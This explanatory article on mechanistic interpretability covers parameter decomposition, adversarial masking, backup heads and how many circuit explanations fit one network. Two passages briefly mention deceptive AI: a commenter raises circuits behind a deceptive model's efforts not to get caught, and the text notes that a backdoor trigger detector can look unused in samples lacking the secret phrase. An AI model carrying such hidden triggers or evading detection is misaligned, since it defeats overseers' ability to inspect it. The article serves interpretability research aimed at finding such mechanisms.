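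The any-combination test rules it out because the components for other inputs are supposed to be harmless. Keeping just one of them changes the output from 3a to 6a. Keeping all of them and removing the extra component gives 3,000a. (The one-at-a-time test would also catch this table, since removing any component with a weight of 3 from the full set leaves a total of 0. But that test misses the two redundant paths.)

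The same requirement prevents the equivalent of feature splitting in the weights. If a mechanism needs two subcomponents, training could otherwise replace them with dozens, each suited to one kind of activation, and mark only one as important at a time. Partly switching on the others would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

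A researcher who has explained two inputs separately will usually want one explanation that covers both. Let S₁ be the set of components needed on input x₁, and S₂ the set needed on x₂. The obvious candidate is the union of the two sets, and it works only if

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

The any-combination test guarantees that the union of the components for two inputs gives the right output on both, because running the union on x₁ is one way of removing some unneeded components and keeping others. The all-at-once test doesn't guarantee this, because it checks x₁ only with everything outside S₁ removed. In the lookup table, the union of the components for two inputs has a weight of 6 and gives the wrong output on both.

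Errors don't accumulate as the researcher adds more inputs. If every combination has to stay within some tolerance of the original output, so does the union, however many inputs it covers. Errors can add up in compact proofs, where Gross and colleagues had to assume that the errors in their separate approximations reinforced one another. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to work up from single inputs to narrow tasks, such as closing brackets, and then to a network's whole behaviour. The explanation still gets longer as more inputs are added, because the union grows until it contains every component the network ever needs.

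### Masks chosen to break the output

No one can test every combination of the parts left out. If a network has 10,000 components and needs 200 of them on an input, there are about 10²⁹⁵⁰ ways to remove some selection of the rest, before counting partial removals. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* therefore used random masks. These would be sufficient with enough samples if the masked network's output matched the original's perfectly. But the match is never perfect, and the average error can be small even when the worst error is enormous. After training with random masks alone, Bushnaq and colleagues could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random.

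Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible:

1. Run the original network and the masked network, and measure the KL divergence between their predictions.
2. Calculate how the divergence would change with each mask, and move the masks in the direction that increases it, without leaving the permitted range. This is gradient ascent.
3. Adjust the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the divergence that these masks cause.

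Training updates the adversarial masks three times on each batch of text and carries them over to the next batch, which takes less compute than starting again. It also still uses random masks, mainly because learning can stall early on without them. In an otherwise identical run without the adversarial masks, the decomposition did much worse when most of the unneeded weights were removed.

VPD also treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as a component. This component always has an importance of 0, so the adversarial masks can remove any share of it. If it contained anything the network needs, removing it would increase the error. A separate penalty keeps the difference small.

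A new importance function predicts which subcomponents the network needs. It is an eight-layer transformer that takes in the activations from every layer and every position in the text, including later positions. It is therefore not limited to one token's information, a restriction that caused problems for SPD. Going by its published dimensions, the function has about 540 million weights, while the matrices it helps to decompose have 28 million. Its size is no reason to doubt its predictions, because they are checked using the masks. But the short list of parts needed on one input comes from a very large rule that nobody has explained.

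### Several circuits in one rank-one matrix

VPD's other main addition is a penalty on subcomponents that the network needs often. A rank-one matrix is simple, but it can still contain several unrelated circuits. If circuit A reads direction v_A, circuit B reads v_B, and both write to direction u, then

uv_Aᵀ + uv_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ,

which is still rank one. The usual penalty on importance gives training no reason to separate the circuits. If only one of them is needed at a time, the network needs one subcomponent either way. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative. They also cite a theoretical network with 64 circuits in groups of eight, where eight rank-one matrices could each hold a whole group.

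If all importances are 0 or 1, the frequency penalty for a subcomponent that the network needs at n positions in a batch is proportional to

n log₂(1 + n).

This grows slightly faster than n, so it favours dividing a subcomponent whose circuits work at different times.

| Subcomponents | Positions that need each one | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One, containing both circuits | 1,000 | 9,967 |
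| Two, one per circuit | 500 | 8,969 |
| Two halves of a single circuit | 1,000 | 19,934 |

Separating two real circuits lowers the penalty by about 10%, while cutting one circuit in half doubles it. The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. Rounding off a subcomponent's numbers causes an error wherever the network uses that subcomponent, so the numbers must be more precise for subcomponents used more often if the total error is to stay below a fixed limit. The number of extra bits this takes grows with the logarithm of n. The derivation assumes that errors of the same size do about the same damage for every subcomponent, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by experiment.

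A commenter on the researchers' forum post worried that the whole approach depends on components mattering for only a few tokens. Important circuits, such as those behind a deceptive character's efforts not to get caught, might be active on many. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found two subcomponents that make attention heads attend to recent tokens, even though the model needs them at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. According to the reply, VPD should in theory separate circuits that are needed often but not everywhere, though it may not in practice, and it would have trouble if a layer contained many circuits that were all needed everywhere.

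### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, but not the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of these at each token position, roughly nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

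The second layer has only 848 live subcomponents, while the other layers each have between 1,943 and 3,709. The researchers suspect that something went wrong with the decomposition in the second layer.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks. The last column converts each loss into the share of its training the original model needed to reach that loss, so 10% means that the masked model predicts only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training.

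| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing every subcomponent with an importance of 0 undoes the last 88% of training (last column), even though the losses look close. So the parts marked as unused do contribute something, at least collectively. Random masks do less damage, probably because on average they leave half of each of these parts in place.

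This is still a reasonable result by the standards of the field. In earlier work, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents gave a model equivalent to one with 10% of the original training. VPD replaced the matrices in every layer. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size and training.

#### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. VPD damaged the predictions less than transcoders did when both used the same number of active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or total active parameters. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because it trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train to reproduce each MLP's output.

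They then trained transcoders on the final output too. In this training, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss when transcoders were tested on the kind of input they were trained on, and when they were tested on the other kind.

| Method | Same input as in training | Other kind of input |
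|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

With matched objectives, the best transcoders beat VPD when the test resembled their training but did far worse when it didn't. A transcoder that reproduced what an MLP does would work whether or not its inputs resembled those in training, so these transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 individually and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place. VPD's stability is to be expected, since its training masks a different random set of matrices at each step.

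#### More capacity, the same number of parts

If VPD avoids feature splitting, giving it more subcomponents should not lead it to use more. The researchers ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number. The number of live subcomponents, here meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. (The figure of 9,972 came from a different rule for counting live subcomponents.) By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

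This is good evidence that available space doesn't determine how finely VPD divides a network. Other settings still affect the division. For example, if the frequency penalty is too small, VPD produces fewer subcomponents, and each performs several functions.

A second check is less convincing. For 57% of the latents in a small transcoder, the researchers found more than one latent with a similar output direction in a large one, which suggests splitting. For VPD the figure was 2.7%. But even when two VPD runs differed only in random seed, the closest matches between their rank-one subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of just 0.28. A subcomponent with no close match in another run can't have several, so the low figure could partly reflect this variation between runs.

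#### Larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how easy the subcomponents are to interpret by giving a language model several texts that activate one of them and one text that doesn't, then asking it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders.

*Weights Read and Write Features* reports much worse results on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai trained VPD on one matrix from each of three models and ran a similar test, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also tested whether removing the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature changed that feature more precisely than removing random ones.

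| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, rival method | Precision of VPD edits relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were about as hard to interpret as random groups of text, and its edits were no better than random on any of the three models. The researchers compared VPD with their own method, which trains subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output. The editing test also measures features at that output, which gives their method an advantage over VPD, which is trained on the model's final predictions. VPD is also hard to tune, and the people who know it best did not run these tests. Even so, scores this close to chance raise serious doubts about whether VPD scales to larger models.

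The rival method omits VPD's ablation tests because adding them to a transcoder generally made its results worse. The rival method's subcomponents are easier to interpret, but the comparison doesn't show whether the parts it leaves out are unused.

### How much robustness to demand

VPD trains against adversarial masks, but a more thorough search can still find masks that break the model. The table shows how far the predictions diverge from the original ones after different numbers of gradient steps in the search, which can alter only what the importance scores allow.

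| Steps spent choosing masks | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than uniform guessing, so the any-combination test, taken literally, has failed.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that passing the adversarial test completely would be undesirable. A network in superposition can contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the noise is harmless unless an adversary removes exactly the circuits whose noise is negative. The remaining positive noise then adds up.

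Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a score, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. If an adversary removes the 500 or so negative ones, the total becomes 5. Under a strict test, the network would then count as needing the inactive circuits on this input, and the explanation would have to include nearly everything.

The remedy is to make the adversary use the same masks on many texts. In the example, masks chosen for one text would leave about 500 circuits in place on another. If the signs of the noise on the second text are unrelated to those on the first, the remaining noise is typically only about 0.2. Shared masks can therefore do great damage only if a fault in the decomposition affects many texts.

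VPD's own results already use this remedy. The figures in the table come from masks shared across a batch of 128 texts, so noise peculiar to one text is unlikely to explain a divergence of 40. The search could still exploit some chance patterns, since it has thousands of masks to adjust and only 128 texts. But Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

They suggest deciding how much is enough by considering which removals someone might actually carry out. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove the subcomponents needed for biology, and that selection is very unlikely to match the noise on a text about cooking. If the decomposition is robust to removals of this kind, it may not matter that other removals exist.

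This rule is sensible for editing, and it fits the point that "unused" means nothing until a researcher has said which interventions are allowed. It is harder to apply when the goal is to combine explanations, because that involves a huge number of unions that nobody has listed in advance. But researchers could sample those unions and test them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues propose something close to this as future work, with an adversary that would concentrate on sums of the subcomponents needed for other inputs in the batch.

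#### Six parts or 150

The choice of test greatly affects how large an explanation must be. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction, first with the all-at-once test and then with random and adversarial masks.

| | All-at-once test | Random and adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
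| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only these | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability under adversarial masks | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Of the six subcomponents, four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out the parts that favour other words. Searching with random masks alone gave 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masks broke that set just as badly.

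Bushnaq and colleagues write in the forum post that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, since those rarely use an adversary. The doubt is justified where researchers present a small circuit as everything the network uses. For example, six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but many others affect whether the model outputs it.

The figure of 150 is less certain. The search that found six penalized importance about 11 times as heavily, so that setting may account for some of the gap. The adversarial masks were also tuned to a single prompt, and the researchers argue that an adversary can exploit noise in that situation. Some of the 150 may be there only because removing them would let noise build up, and the experiment doesn't show how many.

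## Redundant mechanisms: when the smallest explanation is incomplete or not unique

An explanation can pass the any-combination test and still leave out a working part of the network, because the test checks that the omitted parts do no harm but not whether one of them does the same job as a part the explanation keeps.

Network B from the grid example has 64 separate detectors that feed an OR. When an image has squares in cells 12 and 40, the detectors for those cells both output 1, and the network answers "yes". Removing either detector alone leaves the answer at "yes", but removing both changes it to "no". Since either detector is enough to produce the answer, there are two smallest explanations, one containing only detector 12 and the other only detector 40. Each omits a detector that also found a square and passed the result to the OR.

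Whether the network "uses" the second square depends on the definition.

| A part counts as used if... | Verdict |
|---|---|
| removing it alone changes the answer on this image | Neither detector is used |
| it belongs to the smallest explanation the researcher chose | One detector is used, and it could be either |
| removing it changes the answer once certain other parts are gone | Both are used |
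| removing it alone changes the answer on some image in a set that includes single squares | Both are used |

The first definition is the least satisfactory because it leaves nothing to explain the "yes". Under the any-combination test, a researcher can never mark both detectors as unused, but can keep detector 12 alone, detector 40 alone, or both. A penalty on the number of parts rules out keeping both, but leaves no basis for choosing between the two detectors.

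The choice of output matters too. If the network added up its detectors' outputs to count the squares, removing either detector would change the count from 2 to 1. Both would then be necessary, and there would be only one smallest explanation.

The choice of decomposition method can also unintentionally determine whether an explanation includes both detectors. With SPD, detector 12's importance would depend only on cell 12, and it would have to be 1 whenever that cell contains a square, because some images contain no other square. SPD would therefore keep both detectors when there are two squares. VPD's importance function uses the whole input, so it could learn to drop one of them in that case, which would make the explanation shorter but less complete.

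### AND, OR and sums

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish between parts that combine as an AND, as an OR, or as a sum. Most circuit searches use noising, which starts from a normal run and replaces activations with those from an altered input. Denoising starts from a run on the altered input and restores the normal activations. The two methods give different results when two parts feed a third.

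| How the two parts combine | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Changes the output | No change |
| OR | No change | Changes the output |
| Sum | Changes the output | Changes the output |

In the two-squares example, the altered input could be an empty image. Restoring either detector's value changes the output from "no" to "yes", so denoising finds both detectors. Noising them one at a time finds neither, because the other detector still produces a "yes". A greedy search would keep one of them.

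Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the results. Connections found only by denoising belong to ORs, those found only by noising belong to ANDs, and those found by both belong to sums. The two searches must be equally strict, or some sums will look like ANDs or ORs. In language models, the ORs they found typically joined backup paths with the same function.

They also prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces the output keeps only one input to each OR. They test completeness by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the network can no longer do the task. The smallest circuit that passes this test keeps every input to an OR but only one input to each AND, because losing one input is enough to break an AND. This circuit may be unable to do the task on its own, so passing the test does not show that a circuit is faithful.

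Neuroscientists have also compared the effects of removing one part with those of removing several together. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on mice preparing to move, in which a region in each half of the brain carries activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one half, the activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggested that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. Because the effect of a single ablation often fits several accounts of how parts depend on one another, Hu and colleagues recommend choosing interventions that distinguish between those accounts.

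### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Both detectors are active whenever there are two squares. Wang and colleagues report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small, by contrast, copy the name only when the name movers are missing. So ablation changes the computation the researcher is trying to explain.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of the heads' contribution this hides. In their version of the task, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. Removing the three name movers reduced this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

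They also prove that measurements on the intact network can't always identify a backup. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed alone, namely none. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the main parts first. If S is the set of main parts, the score for another part u is

growth(u) = (effect of removing u after S is gone) − (effect of removing u while S is in place),

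where the effect is the size of the change in the model's predictions. An irrelevant part scores 0 because it has no effect either time. A part that is equally important both times also scores 0. Only a part that becomes more important gets a positive score.

This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Adding the highest-scoring heads to a circuit that lacked the backups cut its incompleteness by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the method works only if the researcher already knows the main parts.

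#### Were the backups ever dormant?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that parts that seem to step in after an ablation were already responding to the main part beforehand. They vary the main part's signal gradually. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it has the value that goes with the opposite answer. The contribution of a later part r to the right answer then follows a straight line:

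E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If γ_r is negative, r contributes more as the main signal weakens, and the researchers call it a counterweight. Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1. Then r contributes 0 in the intact network, 0.5 when the main signal is at half strength, and 1 when the signal is gone. A dormant backup that switches on could match the first and last values, but it might still contribute 0 at half strength.

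They tested this on language models that judge statements true or false. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

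This is good evidence against a sudden switch for those parts, though other smooth curves could fit too. A backup that acts as a counterweight responds to the main signal in every normal run, so an explanation that omits it leaves out part of the ordinary computation, not just something used when another part fails. But its total contribution in the intact network can still be zero, and ordinary pruning will then remove it.

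Performance can survive an ablation even when other parts don't take over the work of the removed ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the loss, of which the paper attributes 0.51 to changes in other heads and MLPs. Most of the remainder came from two other sources, weaker suppression by heads that suppress copying and the rescaling of activations at the end of the network.

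### Redundant mechanisms that a penalty switches off

Parameter decomposition may also miss redundant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that its training rewards using few components, so if two mechanisms do the same job, training favors switching one off.

They expect this to happen where several mechanisms feed a saturated softmax. A softmax turns scores into probabilities, and it is saturated when one score is so far ahead that raising it further barely changes the probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and two mechanisms each add 8 to the right word's score. The right word's probability is 0.5 with neither mechanism, 0.9997 with one, and 0.9999999 with both. Dropping the second mechanism barely reduces accuracy and lowers the penalty. Adversarial masks don't prevent this, because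 restoring any share of the second mechanism leaves the probability between 0.9997 and 0.9999999. The same can happen inside an attention head, which uses a softmax to divide its attention among positions.

Vigouroux and Sharkey were developing a less compute-intensive method that decomposes only what a model does on chosen inputs and puts everything else into a catch-all component for each weight matrix. The catch-all stays in place on ordinary text, but on the chosen inputs an adversary can remove any share of it, so the other subcomponents have to produce the output without it. A redundant mechanism that training switches off ends up in the catch-all, where nobody examines it.

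To look for such losses, they removed one subcomponent at a time from the full model and from a reduced model containing only the subcomponents in the explanation. If the catch-all contains a substitute, removing a subcomponent should do little damage in the full model and more in the reduced one. They flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

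As a check, they trained a toy transformer with two attention layers to copy a number from 1 to 15. They switched off each layer 40% of the time during training, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy the number without the other. Both layers depended on a final matrix that had no substitute.

| Model | Inputs to explain | Subcomponents found | Signs of missing substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
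| Toy with two attention layers | 15 numbers to copy | Not given | Many |
| 12-layer language model | "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" | 248 | None |
| 4-layer language model | CSS, a language for styling web pages | 1,638 | Some |

The toy result shows that the problem is real when a network has two nearly interchangeable mechanisms. The evidence for CSS is weaker, and the researchers call it preliminary. The test applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it could miss many substitutes. It could also flag substitutes that don't exist, since a model with most of its weights missing may simply be more fragile.

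An editing experiment supports the result for numpy and pandas. The model normally completes the numpy prompt with "np" and the pandas prompt with "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and barely affected other text. If the catch-all had contained a full substitute, the model should still have produced the completion. The researchers also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, after which the model completed each prompt with the other's abbreviation.

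The CSS explanation looked good by the usual measures. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues and was slightly more accurate on its chosen inputs. A model containing only its 1,638 subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, and did much worse on other languages, with a divergence of 2 or more. The subcomponents can therefore reproduce most of the model's behavior on CSS, but these measures can't detect whether a second set could do the same. If one exists, someone trying to erase the model's knowledge of CSS would need to find both sets.

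### How many explanations fit?

The two squares have two smallest explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations a small network can have. They trained networks on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that they could list the possible circuits.

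They searched for explanations in two directions. First, they listed every circuit that gave all the right answers and every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations. Then they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its variables when values were swapped between inputs. They tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

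Part of the variety comes from the choice of cut-off above which a neuron counts as "on". In another XOR network, one neuron in the second hidden layer had its lowest activation when both inputs were 1, a higher one when both were 0, and its highest when they differed. With a cut-off of 0.777, the neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, and the rest of the circuit has to finish computing XOR. Raising the cut-off to 0.987 leaves the neuron on only when the inputs differ, so it has already computed XOR.

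As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search. Training on more functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

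These counts overstate the problem for minimal explanations. The first search accepts any circuit that gives the right answers, even if it contains a smaller circuit that also does, and it doesn't require circuits to be complete. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

When several explanations fit the same network, researchers can respond in two broad ways. They can accept more than one, as long as each is useful for prediction or control. Or they can add criteria, for example by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. They could also test an explanation in many ways instead of optimising one score. Perhaps no reasonable criteria select a single explanation, just as physicists can describe classical mechanics in two mathematical forms that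 make the same predictions.

#### Evidence from language models

Later studies have found several circuits for the same task in language models, but they reach different conclusions about whether the differences matter. Makou and colleagues, whose 75 circuits for copying tokens turned out to share one mechanism, also repeated their search on the same kind of input. They found different connections each time, which did about the same job, and suggest that search methods draw from a class of interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible because changing the method can change what counts as part of the behaviour, while repeating the same method does not.

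How researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Some list particular connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection from its components. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits may seem equally good only because the test restored connections that neither includes.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three models answering two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step usually changed the model's preferred answer from that of the second step (Scar) to that of the first (Simba). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in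 one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

These subsets are enough to change an answer, which is different from being enough to produce it. In the network with two squares, removing one detector never changes the answer because the other replaces it. In Yavuz's experiment, changing either subset alone changes the answer, so the other doesn't preserve it. The result shows that more than one set of neurons can change the answer, but it isn't evidence of backups.

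### Dependence on the inputs

Some redundancy disappears when researchers study more inputs. Suppose they study network B only on images with two squares. A circuit can then omit any one of the 64 detectors, since every image contains a second square. It can't omit two, because it would fail on the image with squares in exactly those two cells. There are therefore 64 smallest circuits, each with 63 detectors and each missing a different one. Adding images with a single square makes all 64 detectors necessary and leaves only one smallest circuit.

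In the interview with Filan, Sharkey illustrates the point with a car. Removing the brakes makes a difference only when the driver is braking. The two situations together show that the part that moves the car is separate from the part that stops it. An explanation based only on a road without stops would leave out the brakes, because they would look unused.

Filan worried about parts that are always active together, such as a car's steering wheel and speedometer. If every journey uses both, counting components per journey favours merging them into one. Filan proposed looking for situations that separate them, such as a treadmill test, where the speedometer matters but the steering wheel doesn't. Sharkey agreed that finding all the distinct mechanisms requires looking at every case where some might be active without others.

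The speedometer and the engine are harder to separate, because the engine drives the speedometer. Sharkey's answer depends on the function to be explained. If the function is to get someone from A to B, and the driver ignores the speedometer, researchers can remove it without affecting the journey. If the speedometer is only one step in a single causal process, there may be no reason to treat it as a separate part. An intervention, such as disconnecting the speedometer while the engine runs, could help separate the two, but observing more journeys would not.

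Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decompositions show that the result can depend strongly on the chosen inputs. In the 4-layer model, the numpy and pandas prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition, but the targeted decomposition has only 77. One reason is that the method may merge two subcomponents that always act together with constant strengths on the chosen inputs. In the toy network with an inserted 2 by 2 identity matrix, decomposing for one input recovered only the slice of the matrix which that input uses, while decomposing for three inputs recovered the whole matrix.

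This is why the method still includes ordinary text during training. When the researchers trained only on the two prompts, the subcomponents reproduced the right completions but were arbitrary in directions that the prompts never used. Removing these subcomponents badly disrupted the model on other text.

A part that is unused on the inputs studied may still be needed on others. Random sampling can limit this risk for similar inputs. If a part is removable on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, researchers can be 95% confident that the network needs it on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from other sources, and even a rare need may be important. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave when it encounters a secret phrase, the mechanism that detects the phrase can look unused in any sample that doesn't contain the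 phrase.

### Choosing among explanations

One option is to prefer the shortest explanation. Sharkey leans this way in the interview with Filan, at least when describing what researchers want. If the aim is to predict what the intact network will do on the inputs studied, describing a backup makes the explanation longer without improving the prediction. But the two squares tie on length, so this rule can't choose between them. Even when one explanation is shorter, the difference may be trivial, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. The shortest explanation also predicts the wrong result for an ablation, because someone who knows only about detector 12 will expect removing it to change the answer.

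Researchers could instead report every minimal explanation. This shows which parts are indispensable, because they appear in every one, and which can replace each other. But the list soon becomes too long to read. A network with 20 independent pairs of interchangeable parts has 2²⁰, or about a million, smallest explanations for only 40 parts. Makou and colleagues propose repeating a search and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. This is a practical way to find a stable core, but it handles redundancy badly. If each search finds one of the two detectors, the majority rule keeps whichever happened to appear more often, and drops both if there is a tie.

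Another option is to choose the explanation according to its purpose. Someone who wants to know why the network output "yes" may need only one detector, while someone who wants to prevent that output needs both. But people reuse explanations, and a researcher who wants to remove a behaviour may later rely on a circuit that was published to explain it.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think an explanation should be faithful to the network as well as useful. They define an explanation as a kind of compression that helps people understand. They also argue that a trained network already contains a unique, implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". A researcher's account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate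 steps also match the network's activations.

By this standard, neither single-detector explanation is fully faithful, because the network's activations include a 1 from the other detector. The standard also rules out many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, since their first search required a circuit to match only the network's answers. However, it conflicts with minimality because it compares activations at every layer, whether or not later layers use them. Taken literally, it would require an explanation of network C to include the cell number, which has no effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define faithfulness over a chosen set of data, so a unique explanation for one set may not hold for another.

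Requiring completeness is the most direct way to include the second square without including the cell number. "Detector 12 or detector 40 is enough" names one more part than the shortest explanation, but it correctly predicts the effect of removing either detector or both. It also removes the tie and takes far less space than a list of alternatives. The extra length seems clearly worth it for anyone who plans to edit a network.

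Finding redundant parts is harder in a language model, where nobody knows them in advance. It requires removing groups of parts, and the number of possible groups is enormous. Methods like the one from Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a known circuit, but they can miss backups for parts that nobody has identified. Requiring completeness under every possible removal would also bring back the problem in the "princess" example, where some of the 150 subcomponents may have been necessary only to cancel noise. A claim of completeness therefore has to specify which removals it covers.
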